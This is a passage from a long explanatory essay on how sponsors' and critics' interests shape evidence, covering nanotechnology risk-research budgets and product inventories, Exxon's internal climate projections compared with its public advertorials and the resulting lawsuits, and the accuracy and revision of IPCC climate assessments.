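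Other agencies also had their own ways of counting. NIOSH counted all its nanotechnology research as safety research because its whole mission is safety, even when a project used nanotechnology to solve other workplace problems. The Food and Drug Administration counted studies of whether nanotechnology drugs worked, not only whether they were safe. The NIH searched its grants for key words and missed at least one relevant subproject. It also omitted from the published total $8 million of safety research funded with economic stimulus money. Some agencies reported the money they were authorised to commit, and others reported the money they had committed.

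Yet the growth in spending was real. Published budget documents show the total for all agencies rising from about $38 million to $90 million, or from 3% to 5% of nanotechnology research. In GAO's figures, spending grew by a factor of about two and a half with or without the doubtful projects, because the overcount grew in proportion to the total. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase. The audit also explains little of it, since agencies already expected to spend about $59 million in 2008 when GAO published its first report.

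Critics had some effect on the research plan. In December 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, concluded that the strategy lacked the essential elements of a research strategy, according to the watchdog's press release *Panel blasts federal nanotech risk research strategy* (2008). The Initiative published a new one in 2011. Most of the 138 researchers, company staff and other outsiders who answered GAO's questionnaire rated the new strategy somewhat or very effective, though GAO had chosen them for their expertise or their dealings with the Initiative, not at random. The strategy still had no targets for measuring progress and no adequate estimate of the research's cost.

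The National Nanotechnology Initiative went on using its totals to claim world leadership. Its *Fact Sheet* (2010) put American spending for 2005 to 2009 at $254 million and described it as more than that of all other countries combined. It estimated Europe's total at about $100 million and Asia's at about $65 million. If 18% of the American figure was wrong, as GAO had found for 2006, the remaining $208 million or so would still be the largest total. But the claim also depends on other governments having counted as generously as the United States did, which nobody had checked.

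### The watchdog's interests

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies called itself "non-partisan, non-advocacy". It also campaigned for a much larger budget for risk research. In comments to the Initiative (*Public Meeting on Research Needs and Priorities*, 2007), the project's director, Rejeski, asked for at least $100 million over two years. In 2008 Maynard asked Congress to reserve at least 10% of federal nanotechnology research money for EHS. On the 2006 budget that would have been $130 million, more than three times the official total.

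The watchdog would not have received any of this money directly, but as an institute focused on risk it gained from a low count of existing research, which strengthened its case and its reputation. Maynard had also spent five years at NIOSH, one of the agencies he thought were underfunded, and had been the first co-chairman of the working group whose strategy he was criticising. That background gave him expert knowledge of the research and a stake in how the government ran it.

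Not all of the watchdog's incentives encouraged alarm. Maynard praised nanotechnology's potential at length and argued that the United States would lose its lead if it neglected the risks. Companies, too, were asking for federal safety research.

Like the Initiative, the watchdog led with the number that best supported its case. Maynard's summary compared $13 million of highly relevant American research with $24 million in Europe. The larger American figure of about $20 million, which nearly closes the gap, appeared in a footnote and an annex. Maynard also compared the $13 million with the Initiative's $68 million, which made the official claim look five times too high. The closer comparison would have been between the Initiative's budget total of $37.7 million and the inventory's $20.4 million, since both were meant to cover research mainly about risk. By that measure, the official figure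 was less than twice the inventory's.

The relevance ratings were less settled than the testimony suggested. In February 2008 the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Federal Nanotech Risk Research Plan Still Comes Up Short* quoted Rejeski as rating 40% of the listed projects highly relevant. Two months later Maynard put the figure at 62 projects, or 25%. The annex to the testimony lists 69 titles as highly relevant, with a note that not all of them concerned manufactured nanomaterials or had funding in 2006. Sixteen have no dollar figure, and the rest add up to about $11.0 million, not $12.8 million. One of the largest projects, at $948,159, is a programme on asthma along the Mexican border.

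An outsider can find these problems because the watchdog published its definitions, its grades and most of its dollar figures. The Initiative deserves credit for publishing the project list, but it left out the dollar amounts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the watchdog's inventory as the basis for an international database of risk research. GAO's audit confirmed that the budget total was too high but put the error at about a fifth.

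Congress never wrote the 10% share into law. The House committee's draft bill would have required it, along with a public database of projects, but Congress did not pass a comprehensive renewal of the Initiative in 2008 or in later attempts up to 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Counting products from their advertisements

The watchdog's most widely cited work was an inventory of consumer goods containing nanomaterials. Rejeski put it first among his reasons for urgency in 2007, when it had more than 380 entries. He argued that workers, consumers and ecosystems were already being exposed to the materials. GAO cited the inventory in 2008 as evidence that more than 500 products might contain nanomaterials.

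The entries came from the internet, mostly from manufacturers' claims about their own products. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies acknowledged on the inventory's website that it had not checked the claims or tested the products, and that some products probably contained no nanomaterials. Manufacturers had a reason to exaggerate their use of nanomaterials while "nano" helped sell golf clubs and face cream. If the word began to frighten customers, manufacturers would have a reason to drop it, and the inventory would shrink even if the products stayed the same.

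In *Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies* (2010), Berube, Searson and colleagues checked the 391 inventory entries that mentioned carbon, gold, silver or iron. They confirmed that 193 of the products (49%) were on sale and that 80 were unavailable. They could not determine the status of the remaining 118, often because the website no longer worked. One maker of tennis rackets told them that its rackets contained no carbon nanoparticles, although the inventory listed the rackets. Nine of the 27 products listed under gold did not use nanotechnology.

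Berube and colleagues concluded that people should not use the inventory to show how widespread nanotechnology had become. They had a grant from the National Science Foundation, the agency with the most misfiled projects in GAO's audit, but the inventory's own disclaimer supports their main criticism. The inventory may also have undercounted products, since it left out those without a website. Products that are no longer on sale may have been listed correctly when they were added.

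The watchdog responded by trying to improve the inventory. It relaunched the list with 1,628 products, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Inventory Finds Increase in Consumer Products Containing Nanoscale Materials*, and invited outside experts to add data. *Nanotechnology in the real world* (Vance, Kuiken, Rejeski and colleagues, 2015) described the redevelopment, which included rating the evidence behind each entry. Fewer than 10% of the entries had evidence that the nanomaterial worked as claimed or was even present, as Physics Today's *Taking stock of the nanotechnology consumer products market* reported. Publishing the ratings was against the watchdog's interest because they showed how weak most of the entries were, but they make the rest of the inventory easier to use.

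Even a perfect list of products would not measure risk, because a cyclist whose bicycle frame contains carbon nanotubes has far less exposure to them than the worker who poured the powder into the resin.

### What companies volunteered

The watchdog relied on advertisements partly because no government kept a register of nanomaterials. Britain and the United States both tried asking companies to report what they made. The British scheme ran for two years from September 2006 and received only about a dozen submissions.

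The EPA opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. By that December, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials, according to the agency's interim report of January 2009. The EPA estimated that about 90% of the different nanomaterials likely to be on the market had gone unreported. Only four companies had agreed to develop new safety data, the more demanding half of the programme.

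Companies had little reason to volunteer information, because a report could reveal a trade secret or attract a regulator's attention, and competitors that kept quiet avoided both risks. The companies that did report may also have had the least to hide, so officials could not assume that the unreported materials resembled the reported ones.

The EPA could require companies to report under the Toxic Substances Control Act, but its general rule applied only above certain production volumes. GAO warned in 2012 that manufacturers might make nanomaterials in amounts below those thresholds. In 2017 the agency adopted a rule that required companies to submit one-time reports on many of their nanomaterials.

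### Carbon nanotubes and the comparison with asbestos

In May 2008 Poland and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Nanotechnology* on carbon nanotubes, hollow cylinders that manufacturers use to strengthen plastics and conduct electricity. Some are long, thin and stiff, like the asbestos fibres that cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest and abdomen. The researchers injected several kinds of nanotube into the abdomens of mice, and gave other mice long or short asbestos fibres. Within a week the long nanotubes caused inflammation and scar-like lesions similar to those from long asbestos, while short or tangled nanotubes did not.

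Maynard co-wrote the paper, so the warning came partly from the watchdog. But it was more useful than a tally of products, because it identified which nanotubes might be dangerous and why, and other laboratories could test the idea. The experiment was still only a small pilot that looked for early damage, not cancer. Because the researchers injected the nanotubes, it also didn't show whether inhaled ones would reach the lining of the chest in large enough numbers to cause harm.

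Carbon nanotubes were among the materials that federal EHS projects studied most often in 2010, according to GAO. Some animal studies found lasting scarring of the lungs or interference with cell division, but others did not, and the nanotubes' length and purity both seemed to affect the results. In 2013 NIOSH recommended that employers keep the air workers breathe below one microgram of carbon nanotubes and nanofibres per cubic metre, a very low but non-binding limit.

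In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified one stiff, multi-walled type of carbon nanotube, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It judged the evidence on other carbon nanotubes too weak to classify them. In 2016 a Japanese team reported that rats that breathed MWCNT-7 for two years developed more lung cancers than unexposed rats, though not mesothelioma.

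The early warning was therefore partly right. At least one kind of carbon nanotube can cause cancer in animals, and its shape probably contributes, but the evidence does not support treating all carbon nanotubes as a new asbestos. Evidence from people will take longer because mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure and few workers handled nanotubes before the 2000s.

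## Companies that say less than they know: Exxon and global warming

When companies declined to report their nanomaterials, officials could only guess at what the companies knew. Much more is public about Exxon, because journalists and courts obtained many of its internal papers on global warming. Historians can compare what Exxon's staff told one another with what the company told the public.

In July 1977, Exxon scientist James Black briefed the oil company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs, from a climate scientist's paper published four months earlier, showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. In 2000, after merging with Mobil, the company ran a newspaper advertisement on climate change titled "Unsettled Science".

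### Good research and public doubt

An oil company needs accurate climate science for its own decisions. Its wells and refineries last for decades, so it loses money if it misjudges the climate or the laws governments might pass in response. In a 1981 review, Exxon staff wrote that their research was giving the company a detailed understanding of the federal carbon dioxide programme, which it needed "for its own planning". According to the campaigner Aaron Regunberg's *New Documents Expose Exxon’s Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence* (2026), a company paper from 1992 considered how melting Arctic ice could affect profits.

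Exxon gains if voters and legislators doubt climate science, because doubt delays limits on fossil fuels. Its 1980 communications plan, aimed at "opinion leaders who are not scientists", warned that public decisions on carbon dioxide could restrict fuel burning. By 1988 its strategy was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) quotes these documents and others in which staff valued Exxon's research for its influence. A 1978 memo mentions the research's "great public relations value", and an employee wrote in a 1982 letter that it gave Exxon the credentials to speak with authority.

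A company can pay for honest research and still mislead people if it presents the findings to one audience and doubts about them to another. Its executives don't have to lie, since someone who hears a best estimate and a list of uncertainties may sincerely focus on the uncertainties.

### Scoring the company's projections

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how well the company's scientists had forecast warming. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for projections that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind them. They found 16, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues, and four came from outside research.

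Supran and colleagues compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication until 2019, or until its last year if that came sooner. They first compared the warming per decade. But a projection can get this wrong because its authors misjudged future emissions, even if they understood the climate perfectly. The second measure allows for this by dividing the warming by the change in radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, and scaling the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

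implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

For carbon dioxide alone, the forcing in watts per square metre is 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of final to initial concentration. A rise from 340 to 410 parts per million adds about 1.0 watt per square metre, so a model that projected 0.6°C of warming from that rise would imply about 2.2°C per doubling of carbon dioxide.

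Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. They tallied the results in two ways because some graphs showed several emissions scenarios.

| What they counted | Accurate on warming per decade | Accurate after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| The 12 separate graphs and tables | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

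Of the six projections that failed on warming per decade, four had forecast too little warming and two too much.

Vague forecasts pass this test more easily, because wide error bars make agreement more likely. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with the errors from assuming no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than assuming no warming scores zero. If the world warmed by 0.20°C a decade and a model had projected 0.15°C, the model would score about 75%.

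The 16 projections scored an average of 67%, both on warming per decade and after allowing for forcing. Those from the company's own models averaged 72% and 75% respectively, compared with 69% on both measures for 18 academic and government projections. The average projected warming was nearly the same, at 0.20°C a decade for the company and 0.19°C for the others. The earliest projection, which Black had taken from outside research, overestimated warming by so much that it scored below zero.

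The 16 projections are weaker evidence than 16 separate successes would be, because seven came from one model in 1985 and four from another. The models were also simple ones of a kind that academics used, so Exxon knew about as much as everyone else in the field.

The later accuracy of Exxon's projections can't show what executives believed at the time. In 1982 nobody could be sure that the projections would turn out well, and an Exxon briefing that year noted that there was no unambiguous evidence that the Earth was already warming. The scientists' expectations are better evidence. Their margins of error were similar to those of academics and excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming. In 11 documents from 1979 to 1985, they estimated when this warming would become detectable, and the median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate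 Change (IPCC) announced that it had detected a human influence.

The company's leaders sounded much less sure. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive of ExxonMobil, said that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, because the models were "not that good". Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C.

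### Papers, memos and advertisements

A few quotations can't show what a company usually said, so Supran and Oreskes compared 187 documents in their 2017 study. These included 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements written like opinion articles, which Mobil and later ExxonMobil placed in the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004.

They marked passages that acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused by people, then gave each document an overall label. They treated doubt about whether warming was real as reasonable in documents published up to 1990, and doubt about the human cause as reasonable up to 1995, because the IPCC reached its conclusions on these questions in those years. One author coded all the documents. To check the coding, both authors separately coded 36 documents and agreed on the overall label for 89%.

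| Kind of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. Sixty-four percent of the advertorials suggested that the problem was too hard or too costly to solve, compared with 3% of the peer-reviewed papers. None of the advertorials mentioned that limits on emissions might leave some fossil fuels in the ground, a possibility that 24 of the other documents raised.

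The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 3 of the 18 documents simply acknowledged human-caused warming, while 11 both acknowledged and doubted it and 4 expressed only doubt. The company's private view was therefore more mixed than the 80% figure suggests, but its advertorials usually expressed only doubt.

The dates could also distort the comparison, since nearly all the internal documents were written before 1990 and the advertorials ran later. But the evidence for human-caused warming grew stronger over this period, which should have reduced doubt. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the company's papers and advertorials from the same years also contradicted each other.

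In 1995 Mobil helped write a primer for an industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, rejecting the contrarians' arguments as unconvincing. Two years later, as governments prepared to negotiate emissions limits in Kyoto, nine advertorials promoted doubt. One from Mobil read "Let's face it: The science of climate change is too uncertain" to justify a plan that might damage economies. The "Unsettled Science" advertorial of 2000 used the oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin's reconstruction of temperatures in the Sargasso Sea. Keigwin called this "very misleading", because one part of the Atlantic can't represent the whole planet.

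The candid documents also had far fewer readers. Other researchers had cited the median peer-reviewed paper 21 times, while the advertorials, which cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars, reached millions of people.

### ExxonMobil's reply

After journalists published some of the internal documents in 2015, ExxonMobil called the allegations "deliberately cherry-picked". It listed more than 50 peer-reviewed papers to show that it had not hidden its research, and invited people to read the documents and judge for themselves. Supran and Oreskes did so, and concluded that the company had not suppressed climate science and had contributed to it, but had misled the public about it. One scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, had co-written 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed papers.

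Writing in the journal that had published the study, Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, objected that Supran and Oreskes had examined less than 3% of the available advertorials and had blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered that at most 4% of the companies' *New York Times* advertorials took any position on global warming. They also extended their analysis to 1,448 advertisements, including ones Swarup had pointed out, and reported that this strengthened their result.

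Swarup's point about the two companies is more serious. Before the merger, the advertorials in the 2017 study came from Mobil, while most of the famous internal memos came from Exxon. A 1988 Exxon memo therefore can't show why Mobil bought an advertisement in 1989. Supran and Oreskes replied that they had recorded which company placed each advertorial, and produced a Mobil status report from 1983. The report described considerable scientific uncertainty, but warned that doubling carbon dioxide might warm the world by 1.7°C to 3.3°C and that national concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. This is good evidence that Mobil knew of the danger, though there is much less evidence for Mobil than for Exxon. After the merger, the distinction no longer helps the company, because Kheshgi was contributing to IPCC reports while his employer advertised doubt about the science.

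Swarup also cited a critical review of the study, written by Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University. He said the review was done at ExxonMobil's request but didn't mention that the company had paid for it. According to Supran and Oreskes, ExxonMobil had commissioned the review to defend itself against lawsuits, and Neuendorf had never published it in a peer-reviewed journal. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that Neuendorf's criticisms are wrong. People with no part in the lawsuits could test the criticisms better by recoding the documents.

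### The critics' own interests

The Rockefeller Family Fund, which has publicly criticised Exxon's conduct on climate change, gave a grant for Supran's work on the 2023 study. Supran and Oreskes had also advised lawyers in climate cases without pay and supported campaigns for investors to sell fossil fuel shares. Oreskes had once been a paid consultant to Sher Edling, a law firm that has sued ExxonMobil, though the authors said the firm played no part in the study. They disclosed these ties, which are conflicts of interest by the standard applied to company scientists.

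The conflict matters less for the scores because other people can check them. The authors took their scoring rule from an earlier assessment of academic models, which limited their freedom to choose a flattering rule. They also published their data and code, with links to archives of the original documents, so anyone, including ExxonMobil, can repeat the calculation. Even by the least favourable of their four counts, 63% of the projections were accurate.

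The choice of documents leaves more room for bias, because journalists looking for a story found many of them and might have passed over internal forecasts of little or no warming. But ExxonMobil had good reason to publish any such forecasts, and it supplied 22 of the 32 internal documents in the 2017 study. Supran and colleagues found none that ruled out human-caused warming.

The authors' interests are more likely to have affected how they worded their conclusions. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the study the "nail-in-the-coffin" of Exxon's claims of innocence. The study's scores can't support a claim that strong, because accurate projections don't show who approved an advertisement or what that person believed.

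### How the documents came out

Exxon's peer-reviewed papers alone would have made the company look candid about climate change. Their projections matched those of independent scientists, so the usual comparison by sponsor would have found no funding effect. The company's advertorials contradicted the papers, but Exxon might have replied that its researchers spoke only for themselves. The internal memos make that defence much harder, because they show managers receiving the forecasts and staff planning to stress uncertainty. They also include projections from as early as 1977, eight years before the first in the peer-reviewed papers.

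Reporters at InsideClimate News and the *Los Angeles Times* brought the story to wide attention in 2015, using documents from the 1970s and 1980s. ExxonMobil then posted some documents online, and the Climate Investigations Center posted others. The attorneys general of Massachusetts and New York demanded more records. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in 2018 that the state could seek them (Insurance Journal, 2018).

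Massachusetts later sued the company for deceiving consumers and investors. In April 2026 its lawyers filed extracts from the deposition of Joseph Weissman, a scientist in ExxonMobil's former programme to make fuel from algae. Asked about a press release that presented the fuel as a solution to climate change, Weissman called its claims "patently false" and said he had told the company so. Regunberg published this exchange in *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (2026). If Weissman is right, the company exaggerated a remedy for climate change as well as understating the danger. But the state's lawyers chose the extracts to persuade a judge to let them investigate further, while ExxonMobil was trying to limit the investigation.

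### The court cases

In an important early case, New York's attorney general accused ExxonMobil of misleading shareholders about its "proxy cost", a price on carbon that it used internally to prepare for future regulation. The state alleged that this made the company look more prudent about climate risk than it was. A judge dismissed the case after a trial in 2019, so an alleged gap between public and internal figures is not always proven in court.

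Other cases are ongoing. In November 2025, a Connecticut court rejected all of ExxonMobil's motions to strike the state's consumer fraud suit, according to *Connecticut Wins Major Ruling Against Exxon, Sending Climate Deception Case Toward Trial* (2025) by the Center for Climate Integrity, which campaigns against oil companies. ExxonMobil has sued Massachusetts, alleging that the state mishandled a public records request about whether it followed its own climate law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon, Massachusetts Clash Over Climate Damages, Public Records* (2026).

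On 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard a case that may determine the future of many of these suits. Boulder, Colorado, wants ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor to pay for climate damage, and the companies argue that federal law bars such claims in state courts. The justices appeared divided, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026). Climate Solutions News (2026) reported that more than two dozen similar suits were pending in September and that none had reached trial.

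On 2 November, Oregon judge Adele Ridenour ruled that Multnomah County could proceed with a suit for more than $51 billion against ExxonMobil and other defendants. The companies had argued that the federal Clean Air Act barred the claims because they concerned emissions from other states and countries. Ridenour held that the claims arose from the companies' alleged misrepresentations and failures to warn, according to Multnomah County (2026), so what the companies knew and told the public is central to the case. The ruling is not a finding that ExxonMobil deceived anyone, because judges assume a plaintiff's allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a suit.

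## Expert panels between exaggeration and understatement: climate assessments

While ExxonMobil advertised doubt about climate science, governments relied mainly on the IPCC for their understanding of it. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the panel, which does no research itself. Every six years or so, unpaid scientists summarise published research, and the panel's member governments endorse the result. Enough time has passed since the early assessments to check the charges of exaggeration and understatement against measurements.

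### From first draft to approved summary

The Sixth Assessment Report, which the panel completed in 2023, involved 782 authors and 66,000 peer-reviewed articles, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of warming, and ways to cut emissions. Each group's authors write a first draft and invite comments from any expert who registers. They then send experts and governments a second draft, with a first version of a short "summary for policymakers". The authors must answer every comment on both drafts in writing, and the panel publishes the drafts, comments and answers with the final report. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment. At least two review editors follow the work on each chapter, according to Herrando-Pérez (2019).

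Government delegates then meet the authors and agree on the summary line by line. The authors are there to keep any change consistent with the full report (IPCC fact sheet, 2024). Delegates accept the full report without discussing its wording. The authors may afterwards edit it to match the summary, but must list those changes in writing.

Caution or alarm could enter a climate assessment at several stages. *Politics of approval* points out that governments have influence before the writing starts, because they approve the outline and nominate authors. Those authors depend on what journals have published by a cut-off date, and journals may prefer striking results. The authors may also drop the most extreme estimates because they have to agree with one another. Whoever writes the summary has to choose a few findings from thousands.

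### What governments change

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. In the 2014 summary on the effects of warming, the researchers counted 886 revisions, 598 of which the summary's writers had made before the meeting with governments began. Most of those were for clarity, rigour or explanation. But Mach and some of her colleagues had helped to run the working group that produced this summary, and they classified the revisions themselves.

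In the 2014 summary on reducing emissions, delegates and authors cut three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income, and shortened the section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233. In the same assessment, a passage on the recent slowdown in warming, which sceptics had emphasised, grew from 54 words to 128, and one on global economic damage grew from 113 to 259.

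Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, recorded which countries had objected to or defended 574 statements in six summaries. The main split was between older industrial powers, such as the United States, and newer ones, such as India, which disagree about who should pay for cutting emissions, rather than between big emitters and the countries most vulnerable to warming. A country's voting position at the United Nations accounted for 48% of the variation in its stance, and its total emissions for 13%. Big emitters also seemed to agree with each other more often where the science was uncertain, which would let them weaken a finding together, but Hai called this evidence only suggestive. His source, an NGO's notes on the meetings, does not name every country that spoke, and small delegations often lack the staff to speak.

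Deleting a phrase from the summary can have consequences years later. During approval of the Sixth Assessment, China proposed milder wording than "the phase-out of fossil fuels", and Saudi Arabia and India wanted the phrase removed. The final summary on reducing emissions uses "phase-out" only once, in reference to facilities. In December 2023 the Emirati president of the UN climate talks said there was "no science" behind demands for a fossil fuel phase-out to keep warming below 1.5°C. A spokesperson said he was quoting the science.

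Governments do not always get the changes they want. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a reference to cumulative emissions, the total carbon dioxide that people have released, which largely determines how much the planet warms. According to *Changing climate change*, the assessment's authors had heard rumours of the objections and prepared for them. The passage survived and nearly doubled in length. The approval meetings seem to weaken the policy message more than the account of the physical danger, although countries that expect to pay for emission cuts have an interest in softening both.

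### Two opposite accusations

The first accusation is that climate scientists exaggerate to win research money and media attention. Agencies do fund research on problems that seem serious, so the incentive exists. But a scientist who calls a question settled also weakens the case for funding more research on it.

Brysse and colleagues argued the opposite, that scientists err "on the side of least drama". They relied mainly on other researchers' comparisons of projections with measurements:

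- In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. From 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3.
- In 2007 the summer ice in the Arctic shrank below anything in the climate models that the panel had assessed.
- None of the panel's projections had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

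They also reported evidence that fit less well. The 1990 assessment had projected too much warming, and the panel's statements on hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of a later group of ten experts.

Brysse and colleagues gave several reasons for scientists' caution. Scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. The usual 5% significance threshold also encourages caution, because it guards against reporting an effect that isn't there (a Type 1 error) but does much less to prevent missing one that is (a Type 2 error). The researchers found a similar reluctance among geologists in the 1980s, many of whom resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, though no industry or government had a stake in the answer.

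Scientists also remember what happened to colleagues who raised a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". A hole comparable to some Antarctic holes did form over the Arctic in 2011. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC assessments, told Brysse that the panel had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities in every report. He thought attacks on Ben Santer, who led the 1995 chapter attributing warming to people, had made later authors more careful.

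The clearest case of caution is the IPCC's 2007 projection of sea level. Satellites had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models predicted. The panel did not trust the models, so it left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. It projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100 and explained the omission. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. Several contributors later said that they had made the best judgement possible at the time. That is a fair defence of the omission, but not of giving 59 centimetres as the upper figure. Anyone who took that figure as the worst case, which planners need to know when deciding how high to build a sea wall, would have been misled.

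The general claim is weaker than this example. Brysse and colleagues relied on a handful of reviews that used much of the same data, over periods as short as 14 years. They could show that some projections had been too low, but not that a preference for restraint was the reason. A Princeton research programme funded by the oil company BP paid for part of the work, though BP is unlikely to have wanted this conclusion.

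### Does the summary exaggerate its source?

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist and longtime critic of how the panel handles projections, rejects the idea of least drama, although Brysse and colleagues had used an earlier paper of his as evidence for it. His *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* cites a new study that he says "comprehensively refutes" the idea.

*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) tests whether claims become more alarming as they pass from the IPCC's technical summaries to its summaries for policymakers, and from there to newspapers. Three AI language models scored about 114,000 pairs of matching claims on a scale from −2 (much milder than the source) to +2 (much more severe). In all six assessments, the summaries for policymakers leaned towards the severe end of the technical evidence, by an average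 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points, or 4% to 13% of the largest possible shift. Newspapers added another 5% to 9%, and in the latest assessment the increase was about the same in left-leaning and right-leaning papers.

The summaries usually stayed within the panel's accepted ranges. If the technical evidence put sea-level rise at between 0.28 and 1.01 metres, a summary that mentioned only the upper figure would be true but still shift the reader's impression. Pielke called the findings preliminary because the data files were not yet available. Agreement among three models on the direction is stronger evidence than one model's result, but the models may share a tendency to rate certain words as severe.

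Galiani and colleagues compared one text with another, while Brysse and colleagues compared projections with what happened, so both can be right. For example, if the technical report projected a sea-level rise of 20 to 60 centimetres, the summary stressed 60 and the sea then rose by 80, the summary would have exaggerated its source and still understated the danger. Something like this may have happened in 2007, when the summary shifted furthest towards severity and the sea-level range left out faster ice flow. Pielke also objects to the claim that scientists understate the danger on purpose, but Brysse and colleagues described an unintended bias.

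His evidence does count against their suggestion that restraint might be stronger in large groups writing an assessment than in individual scientists. If so, it should show in the summaries for policymakers, where authors and governments have to agree on every line, but Galiani and colleagues found a slight shift the other way.

Pielke has interests too, since his newsletter depends on subscribers, many of whom welcome criticism of the IPCC. He may well be right despite this, and so may the scientists he criticises.

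### Scoring the temperature projections

Scoring compares a projection of known date with what later happened, using a stated rule. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues scored 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001 against measurements up to 2017. Supran and colleagues later applied the same test to Exxon's projections.

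Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming per decade, while four projected too much warming and three too little. After Hausfather and colleagues accounted for differences between projected and actual forcing, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

The best-known of these projections shows how this correction works. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published three scenarios, and Hansen presented the results to the US Senate. Scenario A assumed fast growth in emissions and Scenario C drastic cuts. Hansen's team thought Scenario B, which fell between the two, was perhaps the most plausible. In the table, 100 represents what happened between 1988 and 2017.

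| Scenario B | Projection, if the observed value is 100 |
|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 154 |
| Growth in forcing per decade | 127 |
| Warming for each unit of forcing | 154 / 127 = 121 |

Scenario B overestimated the warming by 54%. But it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mostly because of methane and halocarbons, industrial gases that include refrigerants. Adjusting for the difference in forcing reduces the overestimate to about 21%. Part of the remaining gap arises because the models give air temperature everywhere, while the measured records use water temperature at sea. Hausfather and colleagues estimated that this makes models appear about 7% too warm. Correcting for it leaves an overestimate of about 13%, well within the uncertainty.

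Pielke replied, in a comment on a blog post by one of the paper's co-authors, that this confirmed what had "been long obvious", that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He is right about the warming per decade in Scenarios A and B. An official who had planned around Scenario B in 1988 would have prepared for too much warming by 2017, whatever the reason. The corrected figure is the better test of whether the models correctly represent how the climate responds to greenhouse gases.

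Correcting for forcing can also make a model look worse. In 1970 J. Murray Mitchell projected the temperature rise almost exactly, but only because he assumed too little forcing and a climate that was too sensitive to it. His projection therefore matches the observed warming per decade, but not after the correction. Gavin Schmidt acknowledged in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the correction also works badly for Scenario C, in which forcing stops growing after 2000.

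Schmidt, a co-author of the paper, works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, so he had a reason to want the model to score well. The team published its data and code, and had no dedicated funding. The projections also overlap, as Exxon's did, which is a bigger limitation. Five of the 17 came from Hansen's group, three of them from one model.

Past projections of global temperature have not consistently been too high or too low. The lowest-scoring projection of warming per decade, published in 1971 by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, was an underestimate. Schneider, whom critics later accused of advocating exaggeration, explained the 1971 error in 1975 and published a much more accurate projection in 1981. On global temperature, there is little support for accusing climate scientists of either exaggeration or understatement.

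### Sea level and the trouble with ice

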